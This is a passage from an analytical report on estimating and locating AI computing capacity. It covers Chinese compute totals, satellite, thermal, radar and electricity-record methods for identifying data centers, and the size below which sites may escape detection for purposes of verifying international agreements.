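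Unknown tenants don't change the total either, but whose compute it is matters for any comparison between Chinese AI developers. If ByteDance turned out not to be at VNET Bayin, more than half of the compute at the three campuses would have a different owner.

Researchers have some of the missing information. Epoch AI keeps a dataset of over 500 GPU clusters worldwide, but it anonymizes the entries for China and rounds their values to one significant figure before publishing them.

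Company claims are a poor substitute. Huawei's network of sites, which includes Gui'an, Ulanqab and Wuhu, has a cluster of 160,000 chips in 432 supernodes, according to Gizmochina. At the stated performance it would have about 131,000 H100e, more than any campus in the table. But the same account has the cluster running for more than two years by August 2025, and Huawei launched the 910C, the only chip of its time that fits the stated speed, in 2025. The figure may be the largest cluster that the design allows. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) gives another reason for doubt, since it calls a cluster shown by the computer maker Sugon in July 2026 China's first domestically produced one with 100,000 chips. If Huawei had installed 160,000 a year earlier, Sugon's could hardly be the first. (China Daily's account of the exhibit gives no location for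 the Sugon machine.)

### Idle chips and military use

Some estimates of China's compute depend heavily on how many chips are idle. ChinaTalk checks its chip count by estimating how much compute Chinese AI requires. Running chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other applications would keep about 237,000 H100e busy continuously. Chips in service are not always busy, so ChinaTalk divides this figure by 55% to get 431,000, and adds about 128,000 for training. The total, around 558,000 H100e, is the least China would need.

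To get from there to 2.8 million, ChinaTalk assumes that only 20% of the fleet is operating at any moment, with the rest in reserve, in transit, between jobs or not yet fully online. It considers anything from 10% to 30% reasonable, which would give totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. The estimate's match with the count of chips is therefore weak support for it, because a slightly different assumption about idle chips would have produced a very different total. ChinaTalk concedes that both figures could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

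Military and secret government computing is the hardest part of China's AI compute to measure, and there is no credible public estimate of it. This probably has a limited effect on estimates of the national total, because military data centers get chips from the same sources as everyone else: Huawei and its domestic rivals, legal imports, or smugglers. Analysts who count chips at those sources have therefore already included most of the military's chips, without knowing who uses them. A large military share would not necessarily make the total wrong, but it would reduce the share of compute that outsiders can locate, because the military does not publicly announce its data centers or advertise them to customers.

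### Official totals in exaflops

Chinese officials reported a national total of 1,882 exaflops of AI compute in April 2026 (one exaflop is a thousand petaflops). This total may not be directly comparable with the government's 2025 target, which Hanso gives as 300 exaflops, because the target was for 32-bit calculations. AI chips do those much more slowly than the 16-bit and 8-bit calculations that AI mostly uses.

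The amount of compute that 1,882 exaflops represents depends heavily on the numerical precision used. If the figure were for 32-bit calculations, China would need about 28 million H100s to reach it, more than the world had at the end of 2025. At 8 bits, it would take about 950,000 H100s. At 16 bits, the usual choice for such totals, the figure comes to about 1.9 million H100 equivalents.

If the official total is measured at 16-bit precision, it is close to some of the chip-based estimates. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e includes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, and about 1.7 million of it would be in China. The Institute for Progress's estimate for 2026 is well above both the official total and ChinaTalk's, at 4.6 million H100e, or about 3.6 million excluding foreign clouds.

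Timing probably explains part of that gap. The institute expects China's total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews, nearly double its estimate for the previous year. At that pace, the official 1.9 million would have grown to between 2.6 and 2.9 million by the end of 2026. Smuggled chips could account for the rest, because a company that bought them illegally has little reason to declare them to a ministry that publishes statistics. The official total could also be too high if local governments report capacity that is installed on paper but not working.

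Beijing itself may not have complete information about China's AI compute. Liu reports in *China Tightens Control Over AI Data Centers* that officials told large technology companies to build new AI data centers in specific places where the authorities could see more of their operations, or wait longer for licences. Beijing would have less need for such an order if it already knew what every site contained. If the policy works, official statistics should improve, but outsiders will benefit only if Beijing publishes more of what it learns.

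### The share that open sources can place

The three campuses with published estimates together have about 236,000 H100e. That is 14% of China's domestic compute by ChinaTalk's figures, 12% by the official total, and under 7% by the Institute for Progress's figures. The campus estimates also have errors, so a reasonable range is 5–15%. The true share is more likely near 10% than at either end, because China has added chips since ChinaTalk and the officials made their counts in April.

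Open sources are somewhat more informative at the level of towns. The official August figures for Horinger and Ulanqab add up to about 16% of the April national total, assuming officials used the same numerical precision for the local and national figures. Adding Zhangbei raises the share to about 18%, or about 10% of the institute's larger total. The unmeasured part of Wuhu would add a little to either share. Based on the August figures, Horinger and Ulanqab together also appear to have about 100,000 H100e outside the Huawei and VNET campuses.

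Probably 80% to 90% of the AI compute in China has no publicly known location, even at the level of a town, and the share without a known building is higher still. Epoch covers about 45% of AI compute worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. Coverage of China is well below even the low end of that interval.

These figures reflect only public sources. Customers of SemiAnalysis's commercial database can probably locate much more of China's AI compute, and governments with their own satellites and informants can presumably locate even more.

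## What satellite images show about a data center

Many public estimates of a data center's size, including Epoch AI's figure for Horinger, start from satellite images. These show roofs, fans, generators and bare earth but not chips, so analysts have to infer what is inside a building from the equipment outside it. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI says his team concentrates on cooling equipment because direct information about a site's power is often scarce and cooling is a good clue to it. Analysts can then use the power figure to estimate compute and cost.

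### Finding the site

Epoch AI's search for a data center usually begins with a news report, a company announcement, a social media post or another database. Analysts rarely find one by searching images of a whole country. If the sources give only a town or county, Epoch AI's researchers look through free images of the area on Google Earth and from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. New Sentinel-2 images appear often, and each pixel is ten metres across, which is too coarse to show a generator but fine enough to show a large patch of cleared land or a new roof.

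Epoch found Amazon buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, after reading that the company had data centers there. Its researchers searched satellite images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. When they zoomed in, they saw buildings that looked like the ones Amazon had already put up in Indiana. Sometimes the researchers find one site while looking for another, as when they searched a New Albany business park for part of Meta's Prometheus and also found sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

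Finding a data center without a lead is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by an imagery analyst who has also worked on Epoch's database, warns that the buildings may be too generic to recognise unless analysts already know where to look. Automated searches are still mostly an idea, because software would need many example images and would have to tell data centers from other industrial buildings. A large data center that nobody has written about could therefore appear in free images without anyone recognising it.

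### Telling a data center from a warehouse

A big building with a flat, pale roof could be a data center, a warehouse or a factory. To tell them apart, analysts use sharper commercial images, in which each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less. Planet Labs Germany, a satellite imagery company, cites US Commerce Department data showing that 30-centimetre images were already widely available in 2024. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of a recent high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars.

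Epoch looks for a combination of cooling units, backup generators and a substation. Cooling units stand on the roof or around the building and have fans on top. Cooling towers, which evaporate water, have a few very large fans, while air-cooled chillers have many small ones that are clear only in the sharpest images. Backup generators are rectangular boxes without fans, usually in rows beside the building. A warehouse of the same size is more likely to have trucks and loading bays along its edges.

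Substations vary more from country to country. In the United States, a substation is usually an open grey lot of transformers and metal frames. In China and the United Arab Emirates, it is often indoors, so analysts may have to look for the cables coming out of the building. A substation next to a data center may also serve other customers.

Ordinary data centers also have cooling, generators and substations, although they usually need less cooling for their size. Analysts can therefore use the images to rule out a warehouse more easily than to prove that a site runs AI chips. To prove that, they usually also need a company statement, a permit or knowledge of who owns the site.

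### Dating the construction

Images taken months apart show how far construction has progressed, from clearing and foundations to the steel frame, the roof, and then the cooling and electrical equipment. Images from the foundation stage may show where the rows of racks will go. Comparing images over time can also reveal delays. For example, Epoch noticed that Microsoft had paused work on the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in January 2025.

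It is much harder to see when a company switches on its computers, so opening dates are usually estimates. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives the following history and forecast for a campus in Nebraska where land clearing began in November 2021.

| Building | Estimated opening | Main evidence for the date | IT power (MW) | Compute added (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | Roof complete for six months | 79 | 40,000 |
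| 2 | November 2024 | Roof complete for eight months, cooling towers just finished | 79 | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 | Almost no construction work left in mid-May | 79 | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 | Cleared land | 79 | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 | Cleared land | 79 | 401,000 |

Epoch gives an exact day for each opening, but the evidence supports only a range of months. Epoch allowed six months between roofing and opening for Building 1, eight for Building 2, and about five for the buildings at New Carlisle. It waited until April 2025, five months after the estimated opening, to record that it was confident Building 2 was running.

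Gaps between images add to the uncertainty. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a map that uses Epoch's data, assumes that capacity grows steadily between observations. It notes that satellite passes in June and November cannot show what happened in August.

Forecasts are even less certain. Epoch projects that Omaha will have 904,000 H100e by the third quarter of 2028, but 705,000 of those would be in Buildings 4 and 5, and the land for both was empty in May 2026.

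### Checking what companies say

The Federation of American Scientists used satellite images to check announcements by Khazna, a company building a 100 MW data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. In October 2024, Khazna said it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed soil, so the claim was accurate.

On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows that the builders had not finished the foundations, and images from May and June suggest they were still laying concrete. The metal framework was only nearing completion in August. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it is hard to think of a meaning that would fit the April image.

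Khazna first said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but in April 2025 it announced a date of December 2026 for the first phase. Builders were still working on the roof in November 2025, which fits the later date much better. Satellite images could also help settle the conflicting claims about the first phase of Stargate UAE, since cooling equipment for 500 MW should look very different from equipment for 200 MW.

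According to the Federation of American Scientists, aerial photographs of Colossus 1 in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines by April 2025, although the permits offered in 2024 covered only 15 temporary ones. Residents complained, and the company began to remove the unpermitted turbines. By July it had approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. The aerial photographs were taken from an aeroplane hired for the purpose, but the Federation argues that a satellite image would have been good enough to count the turbines.

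The study also used the Colossus images to estimate power. The Memphis utility had published the capacity of two substations at the site, 8 MW for one and a planned 150 MW for the other. A third substation looked about as big as the 150 MW one, so the analyst assumed it had the same capacity. This estimate matches the utility's announcement that the site would get another 150 MW. But it is a weak test of the method, because the announcement came out before the study and the estimate depended on the utility's figure for a similar substation.

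Environmental groups have started to learn these techniques. In February 2026, the Center for Progressive Reform and a North Carolina network held a webinar, *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking*, on how to collect and process satellite images with open-source tools.

### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI turns the cooling measurements it makes at sites like Horinger into power estimates with two formulas:

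IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Epoch estimates the capacity per unit with a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model uses the type of unit, the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor space. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which makes the total cooling capacity somewhat higher than the IT power. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch assumes a peak PUE (the PUE at full capacity) of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

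Suppose a site has ten chillers that can each remove 12 MW of heat, or 120 MW in total. Dividing by a cooling overhead of 1.2 (chosen only for this example) gives an IT power of 100 MW. Multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives a facility power of 140 MW.

Epoch tested the cooling model on a Google building in Omaha. The building has seven cooling towers beside it, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates that the seven towers can remove 210.5 MW of heat, or about 30 MW each. Epoch compared this with a permit document, which gives the towers' nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, every 3 gallons per minute counts as one cooling tower ton, which is 4,396 watts. The towers' nominal capacity is therefore 48,160 tons, or about 211.7 MW, which is within 1% of the model's estimate.

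This close match confirms only the cooling capacity. Epoch's entry for the Omaha campus gives each building 79 MW of IT power, little more than a third of 210.5 MW. Normal cooling overhead is much too small to explain the difference. Google may have installed spare towers in case some break down, or may need extra capacity on hot days. Treating the towers' full capacity as computing power would more than double Epoch's figure for the building.

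### How far off the estimates can be

The same cooling unit can remove very different amounts of heat depending on operator settings such as fan speed. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch's model predicts.

In practice, Epoch has found smaller errors. Its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity. In other cases, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of another reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips. These results probably overstate the model's accuracy slightly, because Epoch used the same reference data to adjust the model.

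Epoch's IT power estimates all have a margin of error of a factor of 1.4, which makes the ranking of the largest American campuses uncertain. For a site listed at 500 MW, there is an 80% chance that the true figure is between about 360 and 700 MW.

Analysts can estimate a data center's power more accurately when they have several kinds of evidence. For Abilene, Epoch had six estimates of facility power, some from direct reports and others from its models of cooling and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. That comes to nearly 1.2 GW for all eight buildings, within a range of 1.1 to 1.5 GW. Abilene is unusually well documented, so analysts can expect less agreement between estimates at most other sites.

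Epoch's estimated capacity range for Colossus 1 was wider, at about 200 to 500 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The published capacity was 300 MW.

The largest errors come from misidentifying the equipment. When Epoch first analysed Fairwater Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers, and its model returned 1.5 GW. Evaporating water carries away far more heat than blowing air over dry coils, so the model greatly overestimated how much heat the fans could remove. For comparison, Epoch put the operating part of the entire campus at 369 MW in July 2026.

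Epoch's researchers could tell that 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size. A 50% error would have been harder to notice, which is one reason to look for permits and company documents even when the images are clear.

Air permits are also an imperfect guide to a data center's size. The backup generators they list can often power the whole site, but the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup power than that, so an estimate based on generators alone could be too low. Companies also change their plans after they apply.

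### Heim and Pilz's doubts

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, researchers who study AI computing power, argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking its spread. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their argument, it is difficult to tell from an image how many chips a data center has, what type they are, or how much power it uses.

A year later, Epoch AI published power estimates for 13 large American campuses. By late November 2026, its database covered 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power. Heim and Pilz therefore seem to have been too pessimistic about how much outsiders could learn about power. But Epoch estimates how much power a site *could* use, which is easier than measuring how much it is using. It also relies on permits, company statements and sales data, so its success does not show that images alone would have been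 enough.

Heim and Pilz's doubts about chips have held up better. In the Omaha table, Building 5 has ten times as much compute as Building 1 on the same 79 MW, only because Epoch expects it to contain newer, more efficient Google chips. As at Horinger, that expectation comes from sales data, not the images. A new building filled with old chips would probably look the same from above.

### What remains out of view

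The tenant can remain unknown even when the size is clear, as at Nusajaya and VNET Bayin. At Omaha, Epoch is sure that Google owns the chips but calls it speculative that Google DeepMind uses them.

An image also cannot show whether chips are training a model or serving users. Parked cars show little more than that staff are probably there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reviews ways of telling training from serving, including network traffic between chips, changes in their memory and the power they draw. A satellite camera cannot measure any of these. Even readings taken inside the building might be misleading, because an operator could disguise the work by changing how it runs.

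At some data centers, even the cooling equipment is not visible in satellite images. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch's cooling model does not cover this design, a significant gap because Amazon is one of the five largest owners of AI compute. However, Epoch expects the design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely. Water-cooled chillers are also usually indoors, and smaller data centers can occupy existing commercial buildings without the usual outward signs.

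### How much of the world's compute Epoch has found

Epoch AI's coverage estimate of 45% (30% to 78%) dates from 6 November 2026. Epoch calculates it by comparing the compute at its known sites with the total from its chip sales data, so errors in either figure affect the result.

The often quoted figure of 15% is from November 2025, when Epoch launched the database. The 13 American sites it then covered had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e that manufacturers had delivered. 404 Media correctly reported 15% as the share of the world's AI compute that Epoch had found, but TechSpot described it as the share that was hidden, so its readers could have concluded that Epoch had found 85%.

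Some compute is missing from Epoch's database because of its selection rules, which mostly exclude data centers that opened before 2024 and give priority to large sites. The database might therefore leave out an older data center full of AI chips, even one that is easy to find.

According to Globaia, only three of the 86 sites in an earlier version of the database were in China, even though Epoch accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States.

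### Radar and government satellites

Ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and a clear sky. Frequent passes do not always help, because a rainy region may be cloudy each time. Radar satellites avoid these limits by sending out radio pulses and recording the echoes. The New Atlantis' *The Open Sky* explains that they can produce clear images at night and through smoke.

Radar could therefore fill gaps in a construction timeline, particularly in cloudy places such as Johor. It would not show which chips are inside a finished building. The Federation of American Scientists suggests radar as a subject for future research on data centers, so its value for this purpose is not yet clear.

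For years American companies could not sell this kind of imagery because the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies objected. The US government granted the first commercial licence in 2015, after foreign companies had begun to meet the demand. In 2022 the Finnish company ICEYE signed a contract to supply Ukraine with radar images.

Governments do not publish the resolution of their best satellites, so outsiders do not know how much sharper their images are than commercial ones. A government with its own satellites can photograph a site repeatedly without paying a vendor for each image. It can also combine the images with informants' reports and intercepted communications, which may reveal more about who uses a site and what chips it has than sharper images would.

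*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes that governments use satellite and aerial images, including infrared, to look for undeclared data centers in other countries. They could do this without a treaty, but a treaty could make it easier by forbidding countries to interfere, as the START nuclear arms agreements did. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check governments' reports about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also recommends combining images with inspections of suspect sites. An inspector inside the building could check the type and number of chips directly.

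## Heat and electricity use as signs of a data center

Photographs can show that a data center is finished, but they rarely show whether its chips are working. Working chips inevitably draw electricity and give off heat. Nearly all the electricity that enters a site leaves as heat, because computing stores almost no energy and very little leaves through the fibre-optic cables. A campus that draws 1 GW therefore gives off about 1 GW of heat.

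How a data center's heat compares with sunlight depends on the area it is spread over. Amazon's New Carlisle campus has 1,037 MW of IT power, or roughly 1,240 MW of facility power with the overhead Epoch AI assumes for Amazon, on 1,200 acres (about 4.9 million square metres). That is about 250 watts per square metre, a quarter of the roughly 1,000 watts per square metre that midday sun delivers.

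Power per square metre is higher when only the buildings are counted. Khazna's data center in Ajman, which the Federation of American Scientists studied, is planned to have 100 MW on 100,000 square metres. That is 1,000 watts per square metre, about the same as midday sunlight. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts a 10 MW facility on about 2,000 square metres, which is five times as much power per square metre.

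These figures make data centers seem easier to detect than they are, because sunlight warms the surface it lands on, while a cooling system carries heat away from surfaces. The land at New Carlisle would be about 35 °C hotter than the surrounding fields if it had to radiate the campus's heat itself, but most of that heat goes into moving air.

### How the heat leaves

Many data centers shed heat by blowing air over hot coils. *Turning down the heat from data centers* (Arizona State University, 2026) describes what the university calls the first direct measurements of air temperature upwind and downwind of data centers, made around Phoenix. At four sites, the air leaving the condensers was 8–14 °C warmer than the surrounding air, according to Construction Dive. Neighbourhoods about 500 metres away were 0.7–2.2 °C warmer. The heat fades quickly because it mixes with so much air. Removing 1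 GW of heat by warming air 10 °C takes about 80,000 cubic metres of air per second.

The Phoenix study measured air temperature. A thermal satellite would mostly miss this warm air, because its camera works at wavelengths that pass through air almost unchanged. It would instead record the temperature of the coils, fan housings, roofs and ground.

Cooling towers are harder to spot by their heat because much of it leaves in water vapour and the tower stays fairly cool. On a summer afternoon, a tower can be cooler than the car park next to it. A site can also release heat into a lake or river, which spreads it over a large surface. Two data centers that use the same amount of power can therefore look very different in a thermal image.

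A data center's chillers should stand out most in thermal images shortly before dawn. At noon, sunlit roofs and asphalt can hide the chillers' extra warmth, but these surfaces cool after sunset while the chips keep producing heat. Thick cloud blocks thermal cameras at any hour.

The table compares the pixel sizes of the main kinds of thermal sensor.

| Sensor | Operator | Width of a thermal pixel | What it can separate |
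|---|---|---|---|
| MODIS | NASA | 1 km | Districts |
| Landsat 8 and 9 | NASA and the US Geological Survey | 100 m | Large buildings |
| ECOSTRESS | NASA, on the International Space Station | About 70 m | Large buildings |
| HotSat-2 | SatVu | 3.5 m | Groups of chillers, substations |
| Drones and aircraft | Anyone allowed to fly there | Usually under 1 m | Individual turbine stacks |

Suppose a chiller covers 30 square metres and is 10 °C warmer than its surroundings. It would raise the average temperature of a 10,000-square-metre Landsat pixel by only 0.03 °C, too little to notice. Fifty such chillers in the same pixel would raise it by 1.5 °C. A single chiller would fill two or three pixels in a HotSat-2 image.

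### Thermal images of data centers

There is still little public evidence from high-resolution thermal satellites. SatVu (2025), a London company, released an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, and said it revealed near-real-time activity, but the image was about two years old or more. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that it came from HotSat-1, and ESA's *About HotSat-1* says that satellite worked only from June to December 2023. A bitcoin mine also differs from a data center, though it uses a similar amount of power.

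HotSat-2 followed on 30 March 2026. UP42's *SatVu*, a catalogue page for buyers of satellite images, shows a HotSat-2 image of a data center in Abilene, presumably the Stargate campus, but gives no temperatures or power estimate.

SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that the company's images can show when cooling systems start up, and when only one building on a supposedly finished campus is drawing power. The pixels are small enough to make this plausible. But SatVu sells the images, and a convincing test would compare them with known opening dates. The company also promises monitoring in any weather, but a thermal camera cannot image the ground through thick cloud.

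Independent research on detecting data centers by their heat has barely begun. The Federation of American Scientists and Friedland and Holloway's poster, *Growing Satellite Data Applications for the Energy Sector* (2025), both suggest thermal images of roofs, chillers and substations as a subject for future work. The poster also includes a satellite record of gas flaring at a Texas export terminal from 2012 to 2021, a use for which satellites already work well. A flame is hot enough to stand out even in a pixel hundreds of metres wide, but a chiller is not. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* calls infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centers, but this is a proposal rather than a measured result.

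### The claim that data centers warm the land for kilometres

*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues, 2026), a widely reported satellite study, probably did not measure heat from data centers. It used MODIS data, reconstructed on a 500-metre grid, for thousands of data centers outside dense cities. It compared the land temperature around each site when it opened with the average over earlier months. The land was about 2 °C warmer on average, with a rise of 1 °C as far as 4.5 km away.

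The sites were too small to cause this much warming. *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* (Judge, 2026) says that most had a capacity of only about 10–20 MW. Spread over a circle with a radius of 4.5 km, 20 MW is about 0.3 watts per square metre. That would warm the ground by about 0.05 °C, even if the wind carried none of the heat away.

Judge argues that concrete roofs and car parks explain the warming, and Masley also blames building surfaces in a blog post. Close to the site, this explanation is more plausible than waste heat, but it is incomplete. Builders usually finish a roof months before a data center opens, yet the reported temperature jumps around the opening date. One site's roofs also could not warm land 4.5 km away. Other construction nearby, wrong opening dates or a flaw in the method may account for the rest.

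### What electricity records show

Electricity records can reveal a data center before it produces any heat to measure. A developer that wants grid power has to tell the utility how much it needs and when. These requests are good evidence of intent, but they don't reliably show what will be built, because developers request power for far more data centers than they will build, as they have in Texas.

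Utility filings and announcements are more reliable once a customer is connected. In May 2025, for example, the Memphis utility said that Colossus 1 was receiving 150 MW and that xAI had requested another 150 MW. Epoch AI has used similar reports about large new customers from MISO, a grid operator in the central United States.

Transmission lines and power plants are useful clues because they are hard to hide. A line's voltage and the number of circuits on its towers limit how much power it can deliver. But a line or plant may serve many customers, so its capacity is only an upper limit on the power any one of them draws from it.

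Most of these records describe how much electricity a site could use, and even in the United States, researchers usually have to estimate actual use. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) uses "reported or inferred" capacity to decide which sites to include, and says earlier work relied on private databases and floor space.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests converting a site's energy use into a number of calculations. The conversion depends on which chips the site has, so an accurate meter reading alone would not be enough to determine how much computing the site does.

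### Flat loads and sudden swings

A data center's load curve, the record of its power use over time, stays high and fairly flat, whereas an office's falls at night. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, large refrigerated buildings and factories that run continuously have similar curves to data centers. They cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW, including sites of up to 500 MW.

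Metal smelters can also be mistaken for data centers, since many run day and night. Ulanqab, where VNET Bayin is located and DeepSeek plans to build, is also a major center for smelting ferroalloys, the iron alloys used to make steel. A steady load of 200 MW there could be a data center or a group of furnaces. An analyst would need other clues to tell them apart, such as cooling equipment, ore deliveries or smoke. Analysts can sometimes rule out Bitcoin mines, because many shut down when electricity prices spike.

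AI training can make a data center's power use much less steady. Thousands of chips may stop calculating at once, for example to save their progress, and then restart together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the data center's power use jumped or fell almost instantly by tens of megawatts when Meta trained Llama 3.1. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s, which would draw about 24 MW by Epoch AI's allowance for power per chip, so the swings must have involved most of the cluster.

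An analyst would need readings every second or so to see these swings, because hourly records average them away. The operator can also smooth them out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that adding servers to a job gradually would disguise the pattern with little loss of performance. Honest operators also have a reason to smooth their load, because sudden swings strain the grid. A battery facility like the one at Colossus 2 can absorb them. A smooth load is therefore little evidence that a site is not training a model.

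Power-quality sensors plugged into sockets in nearby houses might detect a data center without access to its meter. They measure distortions in the voltage, which large banks of server power supplies can cause. But furnaces, large motors and solar equipment also distort the voltage, and it is hard to identify the building responsible from the readings. The readings would be more useful for checking a suspected site than for finding an unknown one.

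### American and Chinese grid data

Neither country routinely publishes how much electricity individual customers use, but the United States publishes far more than China does about its grid. The Energy Information Administration reports hourly demand by region and lists grid-connected US power plants. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes hourly output and emissions for large fossil-fuel plants. State regulators hold public hearings on new plants and electricity prices, although companies often persuade them to keep contract terms secret.

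These records are most revealing when a campus accounts for a large share of its utility's load. The growth of the New Carlisle campus, for example, would be hard to hide in regional data, while a 50 MW site in a big city would barely show.

China mostly publishes monthly electricity totals for the country, its provinces and broad sectors of the economy. State-owned grid companies have the meter readings, so the Chinese government can find out how much a site uses, but outsiders generally cannot. Koopmanschap and Barten classify power monitoring as a method that needs the utility's cooperation, which in China means, in practice, the government's cooperation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* mentions espionage as an alternative way to get grid data.

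Chinese companies and local governments sometimes publish useful figures. For example, the Hohhot press release put China Mobile's 2025 electricity bill at about 290 million yuan. If the company paid 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, its data center used about 830 million kilowatt-hours, an average of 95 MW. A price of 0.30 or 0.45 yuan would make the average about 110 or 74 MW. The price is a guess, but unlike estimates based on fans and substations, this one reflects electricity the site actually used.

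### What on-site turbines hide and reveal

A data center with its own power plant can keep much of its electricity use out of the utility's records. At Colossus 1, Memphis city officials did not know how xAI would power the site, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*.

Gas turbines are much easier than chillers to see in thermal images. A simple turbine turns about 35–40% of its fuel's energy into electricity. Generating 1 GW therefore releases at least 1.5 GW of heat, mostly in exhaust gases at several hundred degrees.

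In April 2025 the law center commissioned a flight over Colossus 1, with a photographer using a handheld thermal camera. The images showed 33 of the 35 turbines giving off heat, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025). This mattered to the dispute because it suggested that the unpermitted turbines were running, not just parked there.

The best-known drone images come from *'A different set of rules'*, a later investigation by the news outlet Floodlight. They mainly show the Southaven plant that powers Colossus 2. In late January 2026 the reporter, Evan Simon, flew a rented thermal drone from the garden of a woman who lived opposite the plant. According to Gillies in *Inside the reporting*, Simon had first tried a nearby park, but airspace rules kept the drone too low to see over the trees.

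Simon showed the images to three specialists, including a former head of air enforcement at the EPA, and concluded that at least 15 turbines were running. According to emails that Floodlight obtained through public records requests, 27 turbines had no permits, and some had been running since at least November. The images could show only which turbines were hot during the flight. The drone also filmed some permitted turbines at Colossus 1, according to Truthdig's *Thermal drone footage shows Musk's AI power plant flouting clean air regulations*.

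A satellite later detected the Southaven plant by its pollution. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures air pollution over North America every hour. Its pixels are about 2 by 4.5 km, too coarse to show a building. The researchers lined up images by wind direction, averaged them over two weeks and subtracted the pollution normally present before the plant opened. Their method had underestimated emissions from seven other American power plants by a factor of 1.78, so they used measurements from those plants to correct the results.

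A plume was first detected in December 2025, when the plant was emitting about 530 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour. After February 2026, emissions averaged 870 kg an hour, with a margin of error of 165 kg. This was about 19 times the amount expected from the 41 permanent turbines that Mississippi had approved. A utility's gas plant 1.5 km away averaged 21 kg an hour, so it could not explain the plume.

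The plant was detectable because its nitrogen oxide emissions were so high. In late July 2026, only 14 of its 69 turbines had the equipment that removes most nitrogen oxides. Gauld and colleagues say their method would have detected nothing if emissions had been at the permitted level. The emissions they detected can't be used to work out how much electricity the site used, because their estimate of emissions per kilowatt-hour assumes that all the turbines without this equipment were running at full capacity. If half of those turbines had been idle, the others would have had to emit twice as much per kilowatt-hour to produce the same total.

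State records show more exactly what was installed. A Mississippi order lists each turbine's type, capacity and arrival date. Total capacity by August was 1,771 MW, well above the 1.2 GW that Measured AI reported for the complex.

Looking for hot exhaust or nitrogen oxides would not work on China's green direct connections, which also bypass the public grid, because wind turbines and solar panels emit neither. Ordinary satellite images should show the turbines, panels and dedicated lines.

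## How small or hidden a site must be to escape notice

Fans, substations, warm roofs and turbine exhaust become harder to notice as a data center gets smaller, and a secretive owner can suppress some of these signs. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that satellites can reliably detect data centers down to about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100e. They were studying how governments could enforce a treaty limiting AI, so they asked whether a searcher could find an undeclared site and recognise it as a data center.

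### Where the 10 MW limit comes from

One argument for the limit is that cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW, so smaller data centers use cooling equipment that many other buildings also have.

| Compute | Power | Typical cooling | How common the equipment is on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers: 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of smaller ones |
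| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers: 3% of buildings, 19% of floor space |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | Packaged air conditioning: 43% of buildings, 58% of floor space |

A 10 MW data center fits in about 2,000 square metres, and a row of cooling towers looks odd beside a building that small. A 1 MW site has the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a hotel. A 0.1 MW site fits in a 12-metre container and has nothing distinctive on the outside.

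This argument assumes a small building. The same machines in a building ten times larger would stand out much less, because more than 40% of American commercial buildings that size have a cooling tower. Some sites well above 10 MW could therefore escape notice, as could those built to Amazon's standard design without obvious fans.

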